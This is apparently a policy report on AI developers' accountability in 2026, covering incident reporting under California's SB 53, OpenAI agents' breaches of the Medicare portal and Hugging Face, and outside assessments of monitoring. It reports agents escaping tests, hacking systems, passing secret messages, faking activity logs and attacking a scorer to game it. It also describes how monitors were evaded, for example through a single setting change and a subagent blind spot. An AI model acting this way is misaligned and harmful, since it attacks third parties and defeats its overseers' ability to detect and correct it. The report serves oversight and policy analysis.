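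The complaint about unequal access in Brussels is more serious. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. Other participants can't answer arguments they haven't heard. Publishing what companies say in such meetings would largely solve this, and the drafters would still get the companies' expertise.

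### Is it the subject or the setting?

The British case doesn't quite fit the claim that companies prefer shaping rules to answering for their conduct. The February 2025 session was about proposed rules, so Google and OpenAI should have been keen to attend, but they made their case in writing instead. They may have wanted to avoid live public questions, whatever the subject, and the roundtables fit that explanation too.

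Companies have also answered questions about their conduct. By November 2026, every company that received the EU AI Office's request about safety had replied, according to the Commission's technology chief. The request was written and backed by possible fines, so the format and the penalty may have influenced the companies' willingness to reply as much as the subject did. Four developers also sent witnesses to the Commons in October 2026 to discuss the safety of their models.

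Inspections also take more work than consultations. A policy team can write a consultation response without involving many engineers, and it has a fixed deadline. Testing an unreleased model requires secure access, technical staff and an agreement on terms, so it would take longer even for an eager company.

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Carter, who told the Lords that Google signed the EU code partly "so that we could be part of that collaborative discussion" on transparency. According to the European Commission, signatories get a continuing role through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. So the prospect of influence helped draw at least one developer into a scheme that also checks its conduct, but this doesn't show that the checks would otherwise have kept Google away.

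A proper test would involve sending the same companies two similar written requests, one about policy and one about conduct, with the same penalty for not answering. The closest pair on record is Onwurah's letter, which Google and OpenAI both answered within 21 days, and the AI Office's informal questions about copyright, which some companies never answered. Neither request carried a fine for not answering. The difference fits the claim, but the Commission hasn't named the companies that didn't answer, and Google and OpenAI may not be among them.

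## Do companies report incidents when a new duty or route appears?

Unlike consultations and inspections, which begin with a government request, incident reports have to begin with the company. California has required frontier developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and that summer AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. The public learned about those break-ins from the companies' voluntary disclosures, journalists and the victims, and apparently not from any report under the California law.

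### Three ways to date the Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is unusually well documented because the government later released its correspondence. An internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models was researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a Medicare statistics service belonging to the agency Services Australia. Information Age's timeline puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese dated it to 18 June. Both dates are probably right, since it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

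OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

| Interval | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
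| Breach to email | 19 June to 10 September | 83 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to about 19 September | 9 days |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

Counting from Albanese's date gives 84 days, but that probably mixes an American date with an Australian one. The security team may also have found the breach some days before 12 August, in which case OpenAI took less time to notice it and longer to report it.

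The first 54 days of the delay and the next 29 have different causes. OpenAI didn't report the breach in June or July because it apparently didn't know about it, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have made no difference then. Somebody at the company knew by 12 August at the latest, and the company chose to delay after that.

Kwon had told the joint committee that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts first. The email shows that by September, OpenAI could explain how the model got in and list what it did. The server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without requiring an account or password. The model's actions included reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen patient records or deleted anything.

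The last of these would have taken time to establish, and a company has good reason to check before it tells a health agency that patients' records are safe. But Services Australia needed the first fact most urgently, because the agency could have used it to fix the flaw. Its staff confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, so the flaw seems to have stayed open for about a month after OpenAI knew of it. Anyone else who found it during that time could also have exploited it. Kwon's later view, that early notice is better even when the information is partial, is plainly right when a flaw is still open.

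His second reason was that OpenAI had no rule for deciding whom to tell and when. "We were trying to come up with a standard to apply", he told the committee, according to The Straits Times. He thought a law could supply that standard. This is fairly persuasive, because OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour and had to judge how serious each case was, as Information Age reports. Even so, an open flaw in a national health agency's server should have been among the first cases it reported.

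The government also added some delay. Services Australia's security staff took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's first email, which offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and began testing the claim after the weekend. A dedicated reporting route with someone on duty would have saved several days, but it wouldn't have shortened the 83 days before the email. Albanese also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

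OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident much faster than the Medicare one. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and within days, while investigators were looking for a culprit, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident, and the company took at least four weeks to report it. The attack on Hugging Face was also far larger, which may be enough to explain the difference, but the two cases fit the suspicion that companies report sooner when an incident is likely to come out anyway.

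### What California's law covers

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" developers and have extra duties, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

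A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Three kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
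- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The report can be brief. It includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

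None of this required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The attack hadn't killed or injured anyone. The deception category didn't apply either, although the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law covers deception only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out this exclusion in July.

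The exclusion makes some sense for ordinary safety tests, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and an office that received a report each time would learn little. The exclusion makes much less sense once the model has left the test and broken into another company. The law, as officials have applied it, doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Cal OES defended the narrow scope and told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An emergency office does have reason to keep the number of reports manageable. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A rule that mostly requires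 reports only after an injury will produce very little evidence before one occurs.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have given the state several ways to get involved. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and nobody can test how officials would have interpreted it, but the incident shows that the compromise, SB 53, left out a kind of event that legislators now want to know about.

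OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would close much of the gap, since it covers the testing stage and doesn't require an injury. In the passage Engadget quotes, however, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor, which a company could meet without telling the state what it found. California would also need to add such events to the list of reportable incidents.

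### Has anyone filed a report?

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published a count of incident reports, and journalists can't get the reports through a public records request. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). The National Law Review notes that Cal OES must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether any reports have been filed.

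Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. If that was still true in August, the companies could have complied fully without filing any incident reports. Her doubt makes more sense for the quarterly risk summaries, which companies also file confidentially, because those don't depend on an accident.

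In the best-known compliance dispute, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation appears to concern the safety framework that large developers must publish and follow, so it is not evidence that OpenAI withheld an incident report.

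AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act was due to open registration for developers in November 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The Act's reporting duties therefore can't produce evidence of compliance before then. Registration shows which companies accept that the law applies to them. But a company can register promptly without having reported, or even found, an incident, so a full list of registrants would count as contact on the scale of uptake.

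Members of the US Congress have introduced a bill that would require companies nationwide to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. In early October the country still had no general duty of that kind, according to The Straits Times.

### The attorney general's subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sought the same information by subpoena. He had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. On 30 September he made public a subpoena to OpenAI, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's incidents and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

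Bonta sued the company on 16 November, less than seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

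Pusateri has a point about other developers, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents broke into systems without permission. But that point doesn't address the complaint about missing documents. If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI complied only partly with the subpoenas.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Months of voluntary disclosure, including a long report on Hugging Face and notices to more than 100 organisations, had not revealed that total. The total is hard to compare with the number of notices, since one incident can affect several organisations and an agent can escape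 a test without affecting any.

The title page of the state's complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, older statutes that apply to any business. It does not cite SB 53, which was written for frontier AI incidents. That fits Cal OES's view that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

### Reading a low number of reports

If Cal OES's first annual summary lists no more than two incidents, the low count might be evidence that developers' models are under control, as developers could claim. The count would also be low if the definition excluded most incidents, if companies failed to notice them, or if companies noticed them but didn't report them. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on each of these three possibilities.

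The legal definition clearly explains part of the low count in California. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and officials had said the most notorious of them wasn't reportable. Mission Local points out that the law also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. California could measure this effect fairly easily by asking companies for two totals, one under the legal definition and one that includes every time an agent left its test environment or entered a system without permission. A large gap would mean the definition was keeping the count low.

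Poor detection is also well documented. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing its old records. That review covers around 50 petabytes of data and uses about 7,000 specialised processors, according to Information Age. A company that spends less on searching will probably find fewer incidents and therefore look safer. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched and found nothing. This is stronger evidence than an answer of "none" with no mention of a search, but how much stronger depends on how thorough the search was.

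To judge how well a developer detects incidents, a regulator would need to know who noticed each one first and how long after it happened. If victims and journalists keep finding incidents before the developer does, the developer is probably missing others. A regulator could also have testers stage harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team catches.

Another method borrows from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate catches. Suppose a developer's own review finds 40 incidents and outside researchers, working separately, find 10. If 8 of those 10 are already on the developer's list, its review seems to catch about 80% of incidents, and the true total is around 50:

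total ≈ (developer's count × outsiders' count) ÷ incidents on both lists = (40 × 10) ÷ 8 = 50

If only 2 of the 10 are on the list, the estimate rises to 200. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, conspicuous attacks are easier for everyone to spot, so both lists would tend to include them and the estimate would be too low. It would still be more informative than a developer's count alone.

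Deliberate silence is the hardest explanation to test from outside. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. By early September, Meta had disclosed incidents too. Meta may have found them only after it started looking, or it may have known earlier and said nothing. The date of its announcement doesn't show which, but its internal records could, if they include when staff first logged each event. An auditor or a court can compare such records with the company's filed reports, and whistleblowers can point to events missing from both.

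Showing that incidents are rare requires exposure data. Eighty losses of control in billions of runs would be a very low rate, but eighty in a few thousand long tests of the most capable agents would be alarming. OpenAI hasn't said how many runs its total covers. A regulator would want the number of runs, how long they lasted, and how many involved agents with tools that could reach outside systems. It would also need to see how the rate changed as the company improved its monitoring, because better monitoring usually raises the number of recorded incidents at first. If a government punished the first developer to report a rise, it would discourage others from looking for incidents.

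California's reporting form won't supply much of this. The statute lists four items, which include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, even though the 15-day limit runs from discovery. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so under a similar limit its notice would have been due by 27 August at the latest, 14 days before it arrived. Services Australia couldn't have worked this out from the date of the breach, and outsiders know the 12 August date only because of the documents released in Canberra.

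## Do companies let outside assessors see enough?

An assessor working inside OpenAI could have looked up when the company first recorded the Medicare breach. AI companies have promised various outside checks since 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let independent researchers in to examine internal systems. The researchers found problems that would have been very hard to spot from outside, but their visits were short and the companies kept considerable control over them.

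### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers independently made all 480 judgements and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest. The study counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

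The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

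A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, so the company may have kept it privately. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all 11 zeros, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%.

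Some of the scores are also too generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or images got those points automatically. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US institute, so each got a point for joining a forum where members could share information. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. The White House had set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, and the study can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway.

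### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would set limits on severe risks, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. On 8 February 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a list of frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On that evidence, at least half of the 16 met the deadline, and others may have published in the last few days before the summit or been missing from the list.

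A framework can meet the deadline and still guarantee outsiders very little, because the company decides when external evaluations happen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for them "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In July 2026 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers share the institute's worries, which is a reason for some caution about the panel's grades. But anyone can check whether a pause commitment is gone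 by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. A company that drops its pause commitment has still published a framework, but it appears to be breaking the other Seoul promise, to stop if it can't keep the risks within its limits.

### What each kind of access can show

A developer might claim that it would quickly notice if one of its AI agents broke out of a test. The access it gives an outside assessor determines how much of that claim the assessor could check.

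An assessor with only the public version of a model can measure how well it hacks, whether it cheats when a task is impossible, and how easily someone could get round its safeguards. These results help show how serious an escape would be, but not whether the company would notice one, because the assessor can see neither the company's monitoring nor its unreleased models. Nobody could have tested the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face from outside, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026).

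A private test interface gives the assessor remote access to an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations so far have worked this way. The assessor can discover a dangerous ability while the company can still delay the release. A company could also supply a copy of its monitoring system, but the assessor would have trouble confirming that the copy matched the system in daily use. The British AI Security Institute similarly couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

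Remote access has security risks too. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but a stolen key to an unreleased model could be much more serious.

An assessor inside the company can test the claim directly by staging bad behaviour and checking whether the monitors catch it. One METR employee did this at Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity identified as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could largely avoid monitoring by changing a single setting so that its activity appeared to come from elsewhere. A bug also made the monitors miss the work of subagents, the helpers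 that an agent launches to do part of its task. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the tester warned them about the attack.

METR considered the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

OpenAI's figures also show why internal access matters. The company had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders couldn't have found this gap from the percentage, but an assessor with internal access could have asked what the unmonitored activity included and which monitors covered the rest.

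| Access | What an assessor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | What the released model can do, and how easily its safeguards fail | Anything about unreleased models or internal monitoring |
| Private test interface | What an unreleased model can do, with or without safeguards | Whether the company's monitors work on its real activity |
| Inside the company | Whether live monitors catch staged misbehaviour, and which activity they miss | Whatever is out of scope, absent from the records or changed after the visit |

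For now, even auditors with access inside a frontier developer depend partly on its honesty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit justifies. They equate level one with the best current practice in AI and recommend it for frontier developers generally. At level two, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Only at level four could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

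### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and suggest changes. OpenAI's 37-page report and the researchers' separate 91-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

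*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the researchers' access. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit, during which they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

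The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The extra visits clearly improved this account, because the researchers substantially revised and expanded their report after each one. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have received conclusions based on a much smaller set of records that OpenAI had selected.

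Wijk and colleagues also reported that they couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and that they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them, and they described those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded agents had made it appear that they ran one command when they had run another. The examples the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden falsifications.

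The agreed scope left out several questions that matter for safety. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although it says agents had used such message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else, and whether the planned fixes would work. The researchers' report is good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks and why, but it is not an independent assessment of whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

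According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said the day before the agreement that a full investigation would try to trace the bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies addressed the causes. It said this could take weeks or months. METR also thought a narrower first inquiry could be useful for establishing basic facts quickly, and the six days at OpenAI achieved that.

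### Control over the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' public report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed them to quote thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The researchers said that, apart from cases they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers had to trust the researchers' judgement, and a future assessor with the same terms might be less careful or less frank.

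The researchers knew that the report could make companies less willing to invite outsiders after a serious incident. They wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. So the main threat to its independence was probably its need for companies to invite it again.

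A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. OpenAI deserves some credit, because it let the researchers in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them more data when they asked. But OpenAI could choose which weeks the researchers examined, and an airline has no such control over what the board examines.

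Companies have accepted looser terms before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The report combined tests of public and privately shared models, information from the companies and the exercise at Anthropic. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The exercise had also produced a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some METR staff saw a redacted version of it, according to METR's *Red teaming Anthropic agent monitoring* (2026).

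Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive details, while the assessor keeps control of the text. The assessor would publish a detailed report at least every three months and explain whether any deletions affected the conclusions. They also discuss clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause may persuade a hesitant company to take part, but if the assessment went badly, the company could withdraw and the public could learn only the dates of the visit.

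Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial ties and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Both papers argue for more outside assessment, and several of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could carry it out. That is a reason to be careful with their estimates of the benefits, though their proposals on conflicts of interest would also restrict their own organisations.

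How long assessors stay matters because developers constantly change their models and monitoring. A monitor that passed a test in March may not cover a tool the company adds in April. American nuclear regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and Charnock and colleagues want a similar continuous presence at AI developers. Permanent assessors would see whether a company fixed the problems they found. But they might become friendly with the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review their findings.

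### From promises to assessments

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact some kinds of confidential information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not promise to admit evaluators.

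By late November, embedded assessors had published more work on OpenAI than on Anthropic, although Amodei had made the more detailed promise. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. They completed the assessment, which lasted longer than the Hugging Face investigation. But it did not give them a continuing presence at OpenAI, and they may have arranged it before Altman made his promise.

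METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so these reviews don't show that the September promise changed anything. Anthropic may have let in evaluators from another organisation, or may still be negotiating terms. Continuous access should take longer to arrange than a single visit, so two months without a public result doesn't yet mean that Anthropic has broken its promise.

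The 2026 White House accord also provides for external auditors. As with embedded assessments, their value will depend on the terms, especially who chooses them and what they can see. An auditor who only checks that a company has a written procedure for monitoring agents could approve it without discovering that the monitors miss subagents. METR does not describe any audit on its list of work up to 23 November as part of the accord, but companies could hire other auditors.

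Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. California's auditor registry can help a company or regulator find an auditor, but it doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire one or show that anyone has completed an audit.

| Arrangement | Stage by late November 2026 | Completed outside assessment |
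|---|---|---|
| Test of Anthropic's agent monitoring | Finished | Yes, three weeks in early 2026 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Agreed 29 July, finished in August | Yes, six days on site |
| Test of OpenAI's agent monitoring | Finished | Yes, three weeks; announced 22 October |
| Anthropic's ongoing embedded evaluators | Promised in September | None known |
| OpenAI's employee-like access for evaluators | Promised in September | The three-week test may count |
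| White House accord's external auditors | Accord reached | None known |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Law passed; duty starts in 2028 | None due yet |

The Illinois law will prevent a large developer from declining an audit, which every voluntary scheme allows. But the developer hires the auditor, so it can still shop around for one, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent. The audit also measures compliance with the law's own requirements, including that a developer's published framework describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could describe a modest approach, follow it faithfully and pass without letting an outsider test its live monitoring.

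## Why do companies hold back?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outside assessors examine their internal systems. Yet neither sent its chief executive to the Australian Senate, and Anthropic took months to give the EU's cybersecurity agency a model that British testers had received before release. Companies usually blame practical obstacles for such delays, while critics tend to suspect stalling. Six overlapping explanations cover most cases. Under each, we would expect a company to react differently when its circumstances change, so the timing of its actions can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong.

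### What a company did, leaving motive aside

In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), the management scholar Christine Oliver divided organisations' responses to outside pressure into five groups, ranging from going along with a demand to trying to change it.

| Response | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Doing what the outside body wants, or copying others that do | Developers answered the EU AI Office's August request about safety |
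| Compromise | Doing part of it, or negotiating the terms | xAI signed one of the EU code's three chapters |
| Avoidance | Hiding non-compliance, shielding some activities from scrutiny, or moving out of reach | Some developers never answered the AI Office's informal copyright questions |
| Defiance | Ignoring, disputing or attacking the demand | Meta publicly refused to sign the EU code |
| Manipulation | Trying to change the demand, or to win over the people behind it | OpenAI asked California to strengthen its incident law |

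When Oliver's labels are used only to describe conduct, they leave the reasons for it open. "Manipulation" sounds like an accusation, but the OpenAI proposal it describes would have given developers more duties. An unanswered letter looks like avoidance even if the company lost it. Oliver went beyond description and predicted which response an organisation would choose, using factors such as the legal force behind the pressure.

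A company can also belong to several groups. Meta lobbied against a draft of the EU code, refused to sign the final text, and sent a witness to the House of Commons the following year.

### Doubt about a body's authority or permanence

A company that agrees to give a public body access has to negotiate terms, clear them with its lawyers and set up secure systems. Much of that work is wasted if the next government abolishes the body, or if another department turns out to make the decisions.

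Changes in American policy have given companies reason to worry. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI in the first week of his second term, and *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes wild swings in policy since then. The testing institute survived under a new name, but OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate their agreements with it. In Brussels, officials in the AI Office reportedly believed that it had too few staff and too little power within the EU to handle a major crisis, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

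But such doubts don't seem to have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed with the American institute in August 2024, about ten weeks before a presidential election whose winner could cancel the order behind it. Both have also given the British institute earlier access than they gave the EU, even though only the EU has a law behind it. A company mainly worried about authority and permanence would probably have done the reverse. These doubts may better explain why Microsoft and xAI signed with the American institute only after the new administration had reshaped it, but neither company is known to have given that reason.

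### Legal exposure

Anything a company tells an outsider may later end up in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which a federal judge ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could also order the release of an assessor's notes on an AI developer. A company that admits assessors takes on more of this risk than a rival that keeps them out, because the assessments create a written record of the company's faults.

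OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and the state cited the figure in its lawsuit against the company. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that reporting such incidents, or even counting them, is dangerous.

This explanation would look weak if a company still refused after the outside body had removed most of the risk, for example by offering a closed session or a safe harbour (a legal promise not to punish specified disclosures). Charnock and colleagues suggest a more modest protection, in which the assessor would warn the developer of any legal demand for its records and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. They accept that some exposure will remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not reassure anyone.

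Google and OpenAI have faced copyright lawsuits, yet both testified under oath in New York, so lawsuits alone can't explain why SpaceX stayed away from the same hearing. Legal risk better explains why a company would give guarded answers than why it wouldn't attend.

### Secrets and security

An assessor who works inside a developer may learn much more than the assessment requires, such as how the company's engineers approach a security problem, and could pick some of this up from conversations in the corridor. Developers also worry that someone could steal an assessor's access to the most capable models and use them to attack computer systems.

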